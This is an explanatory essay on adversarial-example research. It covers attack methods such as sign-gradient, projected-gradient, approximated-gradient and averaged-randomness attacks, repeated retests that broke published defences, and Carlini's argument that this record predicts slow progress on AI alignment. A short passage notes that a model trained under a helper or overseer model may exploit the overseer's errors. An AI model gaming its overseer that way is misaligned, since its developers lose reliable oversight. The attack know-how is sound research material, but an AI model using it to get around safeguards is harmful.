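# Adversarial robustness research as a guide to how fast machine-learning safety problems get solved

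## The claim, and what an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Two groups of researchers showed in 2013 that neural networks have this weakness. Adversarial robustness, the field that tries to remove it, has since produced thousands of papers but no general solution. Some researchers treat that record as evidence about how long other safety problems in machine learning will take to solve, especially alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what their developers intend.

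### The argument

The best-known version comes from Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher who then worked at Google DeepMind. In July 2024 he spoke at the Vienna Alignment Workshop, which drew 129 participants (Tan, 2024, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*). In his talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he presented his own field as a cautionary tale. He showed a photograph of a tabby cat that a classifier labelled correctly with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change to the photograph, the classifier labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini said this mistake harms nobody. But he told his listeners that they had "a harder problem, and maybe less time" than the researchers who had written over nine thousand papers on such failures in ten years and made very limited progress.

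Carlini meant this as a warning and did not set it out as a forecast with premises. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Researchers put a great deal of work into adversarial robustness.
2. They made little progress, even though the problem is easy to state and a proposed solution is, in principle, easy to check.
3. The open problems of alignment resemble this one, and where they differ they are mostly harder.
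4. So a similar amount of work on alignment will probably bring little progress too.

The record is persuasive because the image problem looked so favourable for researchers. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which means computing how the model's error changes with each of its internal parameters, then nudging the parameters to reduce the error. An attacker runs the same computation on the input and nudges the pixels to increase the error. Anyone who can train a model can therefore attack it and test a defence automatically, whereas people have to hunt for bugs in conventional compiled software one by one. Despite this advantage, most published defences failed when properly tested, including one that Carlini broke in a recorded demonstration during the talk.

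Carlini argues that alignment lacks these conveniences. An image has a correct label, but nobody can write a function that equals 1 exactly when a model gives instructions for a bomb. Text is also discrete, so an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount as he can a pixel. Carlini feared that people would claim robustness without defining it, and that no one would be able to tell whether they were right.

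Alignment researchers mostly worry about models that go wrong with no attacker present, so the resemblance needs defending. Carlini argued that an adversary gives an estimate of the worst case, because if someone who is trying to make a model fail cannot do it, the model will not fail by chance either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) had earlier illustrated this with numbers. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million of them has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, but a deliberate search can find it.

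FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the workshop, had drawn a more direct connection the year before in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many alignment methods use a helper model to train or check the main model, and the main model may then gain by exploiting the helper's mistakes. The paper rates this risk for popular research agendas on what it calls a subjective scale. It rates the risk as high for scalable oversight, which covers methods such as having models debate each other in front of a judge, and low to medium for auditing tools. It rates no agenda as free of the risk. These ratings aren't measurements, but they show why adversarial examples might matter for alignment.

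Carlini himself gave two reasons to doubt the parallel. He conceded that his field may have picked too hard a problem by letting the attacker see the whole model and change any pixel. When Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, Carlini agreed that it might, because text has far fewer dimensions to search. But he worried about checking the result. He said he could judge an image defence in two days, but he did not think anyone in the world could do the same for a language model.

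Carlini has not softened his view since. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, calls robustness to small image changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved. It cautions that another decade of work, this time on language models, may fail to produce meaningful progress.

### A forecast from one past case

This kind of reasoning is called reference-class forecasting. In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people who predict from the details of their own case tend to be overconfident, and that they should start with how similar cases turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, later turned this idea into a planning procedure. The planner chooses a class of comparable past projects (the reference class), tabulates how far they ran over budget or schedule, and places the new project in that distribution.

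Carlini's argument departs from the procedure because it uses only one past case, which isn't enough to form a distribution. A planner who knew of a single late railway could learn something about the next one, but not much about the odds of delay.

The other difficulty, which more cases would not remove, is that any problem belongs to many classes at once. Robustness to small image changes is a machine-learning reliability problem. It also belongs to a narrower group of problems in which the defender must rule out every failure while the attacker needs only one. It is a computer-security problem too, and a research topic that quickly became fashionable and drew thousands of papers. Each class contains different problems with different histories, and the forecasting procedure gives no rule for choosing among them. Someone who thinks alignment is a worst-case problem will find the precedent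 alarming, while someone who thinks it is mostly a matter of making models behave well on ordinary inputs will look for other precedents, even if they agree on all the facts about adversarial examples.

### How the attacks work

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image $x$ that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network answer $l$:

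$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps every value within the legal range. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a hard-to-see change that made the network misclassify the image. In one set of altered photographs, the network classified every image as "ostrich".

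Random changes of the same size don't have this effect. On handwritten digits, deliberately chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, strong enough to make the digits barely readable, still left 51% of them correctly classified. Szegedy and colleagues also found that an image made to fool one network often fooled another with a different design or different training data. In one set of tests between pairs of models, the share of images that also fooled the second model varied widely, from 2% to 87%.

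The other group came from computer security, where people had been studying how to evade spam filters since at least 2004. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked malicious-PDF detectors that counted keywords in a file's structure. It is hard to delete parts of a PDF without breaking it but easy to add to one, so the attack only added keywords. Adding five to ten almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector. The attack worked nearly as well when the attackers could not see the detector and had to train a stand-in on 100 sample files.

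Biggio and colleagues began by stating what their attacker wanted, knew and could do. Researchers call this a threat model. Without one, a claim of robustness means little, because no experiment could fairly contradict it. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. A virus writer, for example, wants a virus to be classified as harmless and gains nothing when a harmless file is classified as a virus. Most evaluations assume a white-box attacker, who sees the entire model and its defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that this assumption permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement. The assumption also follows an old rule of cryptography, that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows how it works.

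For images, researchers usually limit the attacker to a maximum change per pixel, written $\epsilon$. A common choice is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary digital image, about 3% of the range from black to white. Real attackers don't have to obey this limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that a model that fails against limited attacks will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Withstanding limited attacks is therefore a minimum standard, and a model could meet it and still be unsafe.

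Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster attack. It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is when the correct answer is $y$. The sign of each entry in the gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attacker ignores the size of the entries and changes every pixel by the full allowance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

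A simple example shows why changes too small to see can flip a classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat". A photograph scores 3, which the standard logistic formula converts to a 95% probability of "cat". An attacker then shifts each pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each shift lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so all 10,000 together lower it by 5, to −2, and the probability of "cat" drops to 12%.

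If the attacker had picked the directions by coin toss, most of the shifts would have cancelled out. The score would typically have changed by 0.05, a hundred times less, which is why random noise does so little. With 100 pixels instead of 10,000, even the best attack would have moved the score by only 0.05. In general, the best attack shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, for $n$ inputs with an average weight of size $m$, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even if the change to each one stays the same.

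Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the effect on a linear model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Perturbing the images with $\epsilon$ at 0.25, which is visible but leaves the digits legible, raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

A deep network is only roughly linear, and only close to the starting image, so one large step can overshoot. The stronger method takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

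$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the edge of that range. This is projected gradient descent, which *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) describes as the multi-step variant of the sign method. The attack on PDF detectors, which came before the sign method, also took repeated gradient steps and projected the result back inside the limit.

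### Measuring robustness, and what "solved" could mean

A defender would like to know the highest loss an attacker can cause within the limit, averaged over inputs $x$ and their correct labels $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

$D$ measures the distance between the original and the altered input. A few hundred or a few thousand random samples are enough to estimate average performance, but nobody can find the maximum by trying every permitted change to a photograph. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they tried. This figure is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because an input that survives one attack may still be vulnerable to another. A better attack can lower the figure years later, even if the model hasn't changed.

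Whether the field made "little progress" depends on what counts as success. The strictest standard is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the model's output. Certified defences provide such proofs for some inputs, and later attacks cannot undo a correct proof. But each proof covers only the kind of change it specifies, so a guarantee for limited changes to pixel values does not extend to rotating the photograph.

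Carlini used a different standard in his talk when he complained that models fail at what any five-year-old can do. By this standard, a model should make mistakes only where people do. This is less strict than requiring proof, since people do err, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note that some adversarial images appear to fool people who have very little time to look. The standard is also broader, because people cope with changes that no threat model includes.

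Engineers would settle for a failure rate low enough for the job. Whether a given rate is low enough depends on who supplies the inputs. Suppose a classifier has a robust accuracy of 70%. It may work very well if the only disturbances are dust and bad lighting, which aren't chosen to be the worst case. But an attacker who can move on to another image after each failure needs between three and four tries on average to cause an error.

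Carlini's assessment depends on the standard he applies. Five months before Vienna, in *Making Adversarial ML Practical*, Carlini (2024) credited researchers with "compelling defenses" across a range of problems. He complained that hardly anyone used them, and that the largest models used neither adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) nor randomized smoothing, a certified defence.

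## How much research was done

Carlini cited a count of papers as evidence that researchers had put a great deal of work into adversarial robustness. For years he kept a list of every paper about adversarial examples on arXiv, the website where most machine-learning researchers post their work. The count is large, but only a minority of those papers proposed a way to defend a model.

### The paper count

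Carlini's (2018) reading list for newcomers, last updated in November 2019, linked to a separate, unfiltered list of "1000+" papers. In a talk in July 2024, he put the total at over nine thousand, or "almost 10,000". His list stopped in September 2025 at 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group there has continued it and had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, for a total of 16,503.

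If a count grows at a constant rate from $N_1$ to $N_2$ over a time $t$, its doubling time is

$$T = t\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(N_2/N_1)}$$

In the continuation, the total rose from 13,697 to 16,503 in 351 days. At that pace, the literature would double in about 43 months. The table applies the same formula to the earlier dates, with ranges where Carlini gave two figures.

| Date | Papers to date | Papers added per year since the row above | Growth per year | Doubling time |
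|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 1,000+ | – | – | – |
| July 2024 | 9,000–10,000 | 1,700–1,900 | 60–64% | 17–18 months |
| September 2025 | 13,697 | 3,200–4,100 | 31–44% | 23–30 months |
| September 2026 | 16,503 | 2,900 | 21% | 43 months |

The first doubling time is probably too short, because "1000+" is a minimum. If the list already held 1,500 papers in November 2019, the doubling time up to the talk was 20 to 22 months.

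The slowdown since then looks real, although part of it could come from the change in who keeps the list. It doesn't mean the field has collapsed. The doubling time lengthens even when output holds steady, because the same number of new papers is a smaller share of a growing total. The continuation averaged 244 papers a month, and July and August 2026 had 220 and 226. Researchers still post about as many papers every five months as Carlini's list held in late 2019.

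### What the list includes and leaves out

Software does most of the selecting. *Adversrial Examples (Related Work)* describes how Peter Lorenz maintains a parallel list modelled on Carlini's. New papers enter automatically, each with an estimated probability that it is about adversarial examples. The estimate comes from a bag-of-words classifier, which looks at the words in a text and ignores their order. About twice a week, Lorenz goes through the new entries and removes the unrelated ones. He keeps any paper that mainly concerns adversarial examples or uses them extensively, whatever its quality, so a small variation on a known attack counts as much as the paper that discovered the problem.

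The Waseda group trained its classifier on Carlini's 13,697 entries to pick the kind of paper he had picked. On papers held back from training, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.998, which means that, given one paper that belonged on the list and one that did not, it would score the one that belonged higher 99.8% of the time.

Even a classifier with a low false-positive rate can produce an inaccurate list of papers on adversarial examples, because most arXiv papers are about other subjects. For *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched 612,495 papers from a ten-year period, and only about one in sixty seemed to concern adversarial examples. At that rate, if a classifier caught every relevant paper but also let in 1% of the others, more than a third of the papers on its list would be irrelevant.

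The continuation also lists every paper that the classifier scores at 40% or higher, including some it rates as more likely irrelevant than relevant. Of the 226 papers listed for August 2026, only 40 score 90% or higher. Papers further down the list cover backdoors, which an attacker plants during training, and planting false documents where a language model will retrieve them. A game-theory paper about dividing defensive resources across a network appears near the bottom. Papers on jailbreaks and other attacks on language models appear throughout. They arguably belong on a broad list, but they inflate the count as a measure of work on the original image problem.

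The list also leaves out papers published only in a journal or at a conference, and any work companies do privately. Zhang (2026) points out in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that companies have strong reasons to protect their models but little reason to publish how, so the public record may understate work on defence in particular.

### Spam filters, from 2004

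The list also covers little of the period before neural networks became dominant, when security researchers studied the same problem under other names. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) treats "adversarial classification", "evasion attack" and "adversarial example" as equivalent terms, and criticizes papers on deep networks for often leaving out the earlier work.

A bibliography on Ecosyste.ms includes three of the early papers. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer rewrites messages to get past the filter and the filter is designed in advance to catch the rewritten messages. In 2005 Lowd and Meek asked how many test messages a spammer would have to send to learn how to evade a filter. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks into types, separating those that corrupt the training data from those that only try to fool the finished model. Biggio's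 attack on PDF detectors came out of this line of research.

Early researchers set looser limits on the attacker. A spammer could rewrite every character of an e-mail as long as the message still sold something, whereas later work on text allowed changes to perhaps a few characters. The defender's problem was much the same, because the attacker could study the filter and adapt to it.

Counting from 2004 makes the record 22 years long instead of 13. It probably adds few papers, because the early work on spam was a small specialism within computer security. Estimates of how many years such problems take should therefore include that work, though omitting it would make little difference to estimates of effort based on the number of papers.

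### People and money

There appears to be no published count of the people who did this work, but the Waseda list includes authors' names, which allows a very rough estimate. Its twenty highest-scoring papers for August 2026 have between one and ten authors each, with an average of a little over four. If the 13,697 papers on Carlini's list had similar teams, they would have around 60,000 author names in total, many of them repeated. That could mean 20,000 people with three papers each, or 6,000 with ten each.

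Even an exact count of authors would not measure effort very well, because a doctoral student who spends four years on robustness counts the same as a colleague who helped with one experiment. The number of researcher-years spent on this research is unknown.

Funding is almost as obscure. The clearest public figures are for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA launched it after the field had lost some of its early confidence. In a programme description quoted in Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019), DARPA called researchers "increasingly pessimistic" and suggested that effective defences might be much harder to develop than new attacks.

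In April 2020 Intel (2020) announced that it and the Georgia Institute of Technology would lead one of the GARD teams under a four-year, multimillion-dollar contract. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the work was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). At $10 million for every fiscal year from 2020 to 2024, the programme would have cost $50 million. That is only a guess, and research programmes often spend less in their last year than at their peak.

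This was a modest sum by DARPA's standards. DefenseScoop also reports that the agency had put more than $2 billion into its AI Next campaign since 2018, or over $300 million a year, so GARD's final budget request was about 3% of the campaign's yearly spending. Universities and company laboratories must have paid for much of the remaining work on robustness, but no one seems to have added up their spending.

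### Attacks, defences and the rest

Nobody has sorted the whole list by type of paper either. Several researchers have sorted samples, and their results differ widely.

Zhang collected 16 surveys of AI security from leading security conferences and labelled the papers they cited. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper. The sample covers adversarial examples and other attacks, such as extracting private training data. It leaves out papers that were mainly about neither attacks nor defences, such as benchmarks.

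The ratio of 1.24 also depends heavily on which surveys happened to exist. One survey of black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see inside the model, cited 34 attack papers for every defence paper. Surveys of certified robustness and of guardrails against jailbreaks cited more defence papers than attack papers. Zhang then looked at other surveys and could calculate a ratio for 15 of them. The ratios averaged 2.15 attacks per defence and ranged from 0.3 to 5.1.

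The difference between research communities is better established, because two separate samples show that machine-learning conferences publish a larger share of defence papers than computer-vision conferences do. In Zhang's sample, the vision conferences CVPR and ECCV had 4.6 and 17 attack papers for each defence paper, while defences slightly outnumbered attacks at the general machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Five years earlier, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) examined more than 400 papers from six leading conferences over three years. About 74% of those at machine-learning conferences dealt with defences, compared with 40% at vision conferences.

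Zhang blames the surplus of attacks on incentives. An attack paper succeeds if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to hold up across models, datasets and attackers who adapt to it. Carlini and colleagues, however, say that researchers do not generally regard breaking a single published defence as a contribution, so papers that attack defences tend to break eight or more at once.

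The two accounts are consistent because attacks on a new kind of system that nobody has tried to protect are easy to publish, while checking another team's defence earns little credit. A large number of attack papers therefore doesn't show that researchers examined defences closely.

Researchers have attacked many new kinds of system. The Waseda entries for July and August 2026 include attacks on thermal-camera pedestrian detectors, traffic forecasts, handwriting recognition and chest X-ray analysis. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed attacks on models that use tables of data, such as network-traffic records, and found 53 papers in 46 journals and conferences. The number of papers rose from 2018 to 2021 and then levelled off, and the review links the levelling off to growing interest in large general-purpose models. None of these counts separates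 out theory, so its share of the literature is unknown.

### How much of it aimed at a general defence

The best evidence comes from Carlini and colleagues, who needed a varied collection of working defences to test whether language models could break them. Their search of arXiv produced just over 10,000 papers that might concern adversarial examples. They then used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to pick out those that might concern defences. Although they preferred wrong inclusions to missed papers, this left only 1,652, or about 16%.

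Next they dropped papers that did not link to public code, and near-duplicates. For example, adversarial training has dozens of variants that differ in ways that matter to the person training the model, but an attacker can probably break them all the same way. After these cuts, 211 papers remained. The team spent a few hours on each and could run the code from only 46. Most of the others relied on outdated software or lacked instructions, and these problems don't show whether the defences worked.

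The 16% is hard to reconcile with the much higher shares at leading conferences. Those conferences are selective and may favour defences more than the rest of the field, and some of the 10,000 papers were probably not about adversarial examples. If 16% of the 13,697 papers on Carlini's full list concern defences, that is about 2,200 papers. With the 45% in Zhang's sample, it would be about 6,100.

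Many of these defences never aimed to be general. DARPA (2019) justified GARD by saying that existing defences targeted specific attacks chosen in advance. The 211 papers, about 2% of those in the search, are a rough guide to how many distinct ideas for a defence the field produced. They leave out every defence without public code and may include some with narrow aims. Even if the true number were several times higher, it would be closer to a thousand than to Carlini's nine thousand. Some attack papers also helped, since nobody can trust a defence until someone has tried hard to break it. But showing that a traffic forecast can be fooled did little to bring a general defence closer.

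## Why most proposed defences failed when retested

Most published defences against adversarial examples followed the same pattern. A team tested its defence with attacks that other researchers had designed for ordinary networks. These attacks mostly failed, so the team published a high robust accuracy. A second team then studied how the defence worked and designed an attack specifically for it (an adaptive attack). This attack brought the accuracy below the published figure, often to almost zero.

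In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn and colleagues count over 50 defences from leading machine-learning conferences that other researchers later broke, often with attack methods that already existed when the defence was published. A field that keeps discarding its defences can publish hundreds and have only a handful that later work can build on.

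### How a defence can pass a test without working

An attacker can use a model's gradient to work out which way to change each pixel. Some defences hide that information but leave the model as easy to fool as before. Researchers call this gradient masking.

A defender might round every pixel to the nearest of 64 brightness levels before passing the image to the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attack then has no direction to move in and returns the original photograph, which the tester counts as a success for the defence. But a change of 8/255 moves a pixel by about two levels, so it still changes the rounded value. The altered photographs that fooled the classifier before will mostly still fool it, even though the attacker can't find them by following the gradient.

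The remedy is to ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. If $g$ is the rounding step and $f$ the classifier, then $g(x)$ is close to $x$, and the attacker can use

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) developed this into a general method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attacker runs the image through the complete defence as usual, but when computing gradients, replaces the step that obstructs them with a smooth function that resembles it. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it still reaches an adversarial example.

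Randomness can also spoil the gradient. If a defender resizes each image by a random amount before classifying it, a gradient computed for one size may be a poor guide to the next. The attacker can average over several random transformations $t_1,\dots,t_k$ at every step:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Athalye and colleagues found that averaging the gradient over ten random draws per step was enough to defeat a defence that switched off neurons at random. Other defences they tested cleaned an image by running it through a second network many times. Over such a long chain of calculations, a gradient can shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The attacker can get around this by approximating the cleaning step, or by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

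Testers can check for gradient masking by comparing attacks. An attack with many small steps should do at least as well as one with a single large step. An attacker who sees the whole model should do at least as well as one who sees only its outputs. If the weaker attack does better in either comparison, the gradient is probably pointing the attack in the wrong direction.

Another check is to let the attacker make very large changes, which should reduce any classifier to guessing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with $\epsilon = 0.5$ can turn every photograph into the same grey square. Yet a 2019 defence based on error-correcting codes still scored nearly 40% at that setting on a ten-class task, where guessing would score about 10%. The paper proposing it cited the accuracy curve containing this result as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients.

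Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, traced the problem to the code, which took logarithms in a way that made the gradient numerically unstable. They removed the unstable operations and switched to a better-behaved loss. This reduced the defence's accuracy at a perturbation size of about 8/255 from the 57% reported in the original paper to less than 20%. Repeating the attack with different target classes and starting points reduced it to less than 5%.

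### The retests

Defensive distillation was an early failure. Its inventors trained a network to reproduce the output probabilities of another network. The trained network's scores for different classes ended up so far apart that the computer rounded the probabilities of the wrong classes to zero, which made the gradient vanish. In 2016 Carlini and David Wagner showed that an attacker could break the defence by dividing all the scores by a large constant, which restores the gradient without changing which class scores highest.

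The following year they examined ten detectors, which try to flag adversarial inputs instead of classifying them correctly, and got past all ten. Carlini and colleagues note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that some of the detectors failed even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was there.

Weak defences also failed when combined. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes successful attacks on a set of detectors working together and on a combined form of feature squeezing, which simplifies an image in several ways and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. These combinations were not much harder to fool than their individual parts.

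Athalye and colleagues then tested the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without offering a proof. They tested each defence under the limits stated in its own paper. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held.

One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the rising column in a thermometer. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. The retest reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. The encoding had made the model worse because the attack used in training was too weak to find the examples the model most needed to learn from. There was already a sign of this weakness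 in the original paper, where images designed to fool a different model cut accuracy to 67%, so an attack made without access to the defence worked better than one made with it.

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, another ICLR paper, proposed a defence that resized and padded images at random. It dismissed a stronger attack that would cover more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over random samples instead of trying every combination, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

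Evaluations seemed to improve after that. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no papers on defences included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The team therefore chose thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and got around all of them, although most of them had already faced some kind of adaptive attack.

The table gives some results from both studies. The datasets and the limits on the attacker differ between defences, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

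| Defence | Retest | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy after retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from parts | 2018 | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleaning the image with a second network) | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
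| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |

The ensemble diversity defence shows how ordinary the mistakes could be. It trained several networks to differ in how they ranked the wrong answers, with the aim that no single alteration would fool them all. The original tests used projected gradient descent and similar attacks, but ran them for only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, then to 7% when they repeated the attack three times on each image. A different attack, which starts from a heavily distorted image that the model already gets wrong and works back towards the original, reduced accuracy to zero, but most of the fall had come from changing the settings of a standard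 attack.

The k-winners-take-all defence was designed to break the gradient. Each layer of the network kept only its largest values and set the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input made the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around the image.

Mixup inference blends each image with others before classifying it. Its developers had tested it with an adaptive attack that averaged several failed alterations to an image. Averaging the gradients at each step instead worked much better and cut accuracy to 43.9%. The underlying model scored 42.5% without the defence, so blending added almost no protection.

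A detector in the same study relied on the idea that random noise disturbs the classification of adversarial images more than that of ordinary ones. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that the classifier's internal scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class, even when noise was added, and the detector caught none of these images.

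All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested failed, but the team chose each one to illustrate a different idea. The sample was therefore not random, and the result does not show that every defence of the period was worthless. The team also says that some of the techniques might help if properly implemented and tested. But all thirteen had passed review at a leading conference, and the team reported on every defence it had selected. It also sent the results to the original authors, and all but one group accepted that the attacks worked. The remaining group didn't reply.

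Adaptive attacks take expert effort, and their results are hard to compare because each defence is tested differently. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein offered a standard alternative called AutoAttack. It combines four attacks that need no manual tuning, including one that uses only the model's outputs and so does not depend on the gradient. They ran it on more than 50 published models. *AUTO-ART*, a review of evaluation methods (Talluri, 2026), reports that accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

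AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. Two of the models near the bottom come from papers that passed peer review at major conferences. The model from *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, published at ICLR 2020, classifies 93.79% of ordinary images correctly, but only 0.26% under attack. The other, from a paper at the 2019 vision conference ICCV, scores 89.16% and 0.28%. For comparison, the leaderboard lists a network with no defence, which scores 94.78% and 0.0%.

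### Why reviewers and authors missed the failures

When an attack fails, the model keeps giving the right answer, whether the defence works or someone made a mistake in the attack. A reviewer reading a paper's list of failed attacks has little way of telling which happened.

Researchers are best placed to find the mistake in their own defence, but they also have reasons not to look very hard. Carlini and colleagues point out in their guide that after spending months on a defence, researchers must suddenly do everything they can to prove it useless. They provide a long checklist of common errors but warn readers not to rely on it, because a worthless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences fail at least one.

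Schwinn and colleagues blame much of the failure on a narrow focus on benchmark scores, combined with too little attention to how researchers obtained them. This focus rewards weak testing, which can itself produce high scores. Suppose researchers try 100 ideas, of which only five work, and test 20 of the other 95 so badly that those 20 appear to work too. If conferences accept whatever scores well, they will publish 25 defences, and 20 of these will fail a proper retest, even if every researcher was honest.

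Retesting could have corrected the record sooner, but few people did it. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing new defences, one re-evaluated earlier ones. They later said that breaking a single defence earned little credit. The work was also slow. Only four of the nine defences from ICLR 2018 had complete public code when Athalye and colleagues wrote up their study, and the team spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them.

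Sharing code removed part of that burden. By 2020 Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defences they tested, publicly or on request. They broke the defences with well-known tools and concluded that the fault lay in how researchers used those tools.

The retests suggest that poor testing explains only part of the field's slow progress, so testing properly from the start would probably not be enough to spare other safety fields the same delays. Better tests would have saved researchers from building on broken ideas and shown sooner which ideas deserved more work, but they would not have made the broken defences work. Most of the defended models that Tramèr and colleagues examined were no more robust than the same models without the defence.

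### Did standard benchmarks end the cycle?

An optimist could argue that AutoAttack and RobustBench ended this problem after 2020, and the RobustBench leaderboard supports this. A copy from April 2026 lists 98 defended models, with the AutoAttack score for each and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. The two figures are within one percentage point of each other for all but four models. The lowest known accuracy is below 10% for five models, all from June 2020 or earlier, and at least 40% for every model from 2021 or later.

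The models on a leaderboard are not a fair sample of what researchers publish. Schwinn and colleagues note that public leaderboards excluded approaches that were hard to evaluate, such as those with random or non-differentiable components. These features were behind many of the earlier failures. RobustBench can therefore show that standard defences now get accurate scores, but it provides little evidence about other defences.

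Researchers kept publishing other kinds of defence, but these had the same problems. Diffusion purification uses an image generator to remove an attacker's changes, with some randomness at each step. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that its apparent robustness collapsed once they computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness. In 2024 another team proposed a defence that combined a network's outputs for the same image at several resolutions. It resisted a range of attacks, but other researchers re-evaluated it a few months later and found severe gradient masking. Also in 2024, Carlini fixed one line of code in Sabre, a defence published at the leading security conference IEEE S&P, and its accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

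Even on the leaderboard, models have sometimes scored higher under AutoAttack because of an added component that did not make them more robust. Four models were more than one percentage point less accurate under a stronger attack than under AutoAttack. Three of them are existing robust models with an extra component. The fourth is a version of k-winners-take-all, whose accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a stronger attack.

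| Addition to an existing model | Original model | With the addition, under AutoAttack | With the addition, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block (NeurIPS 2021) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse (2024), first model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
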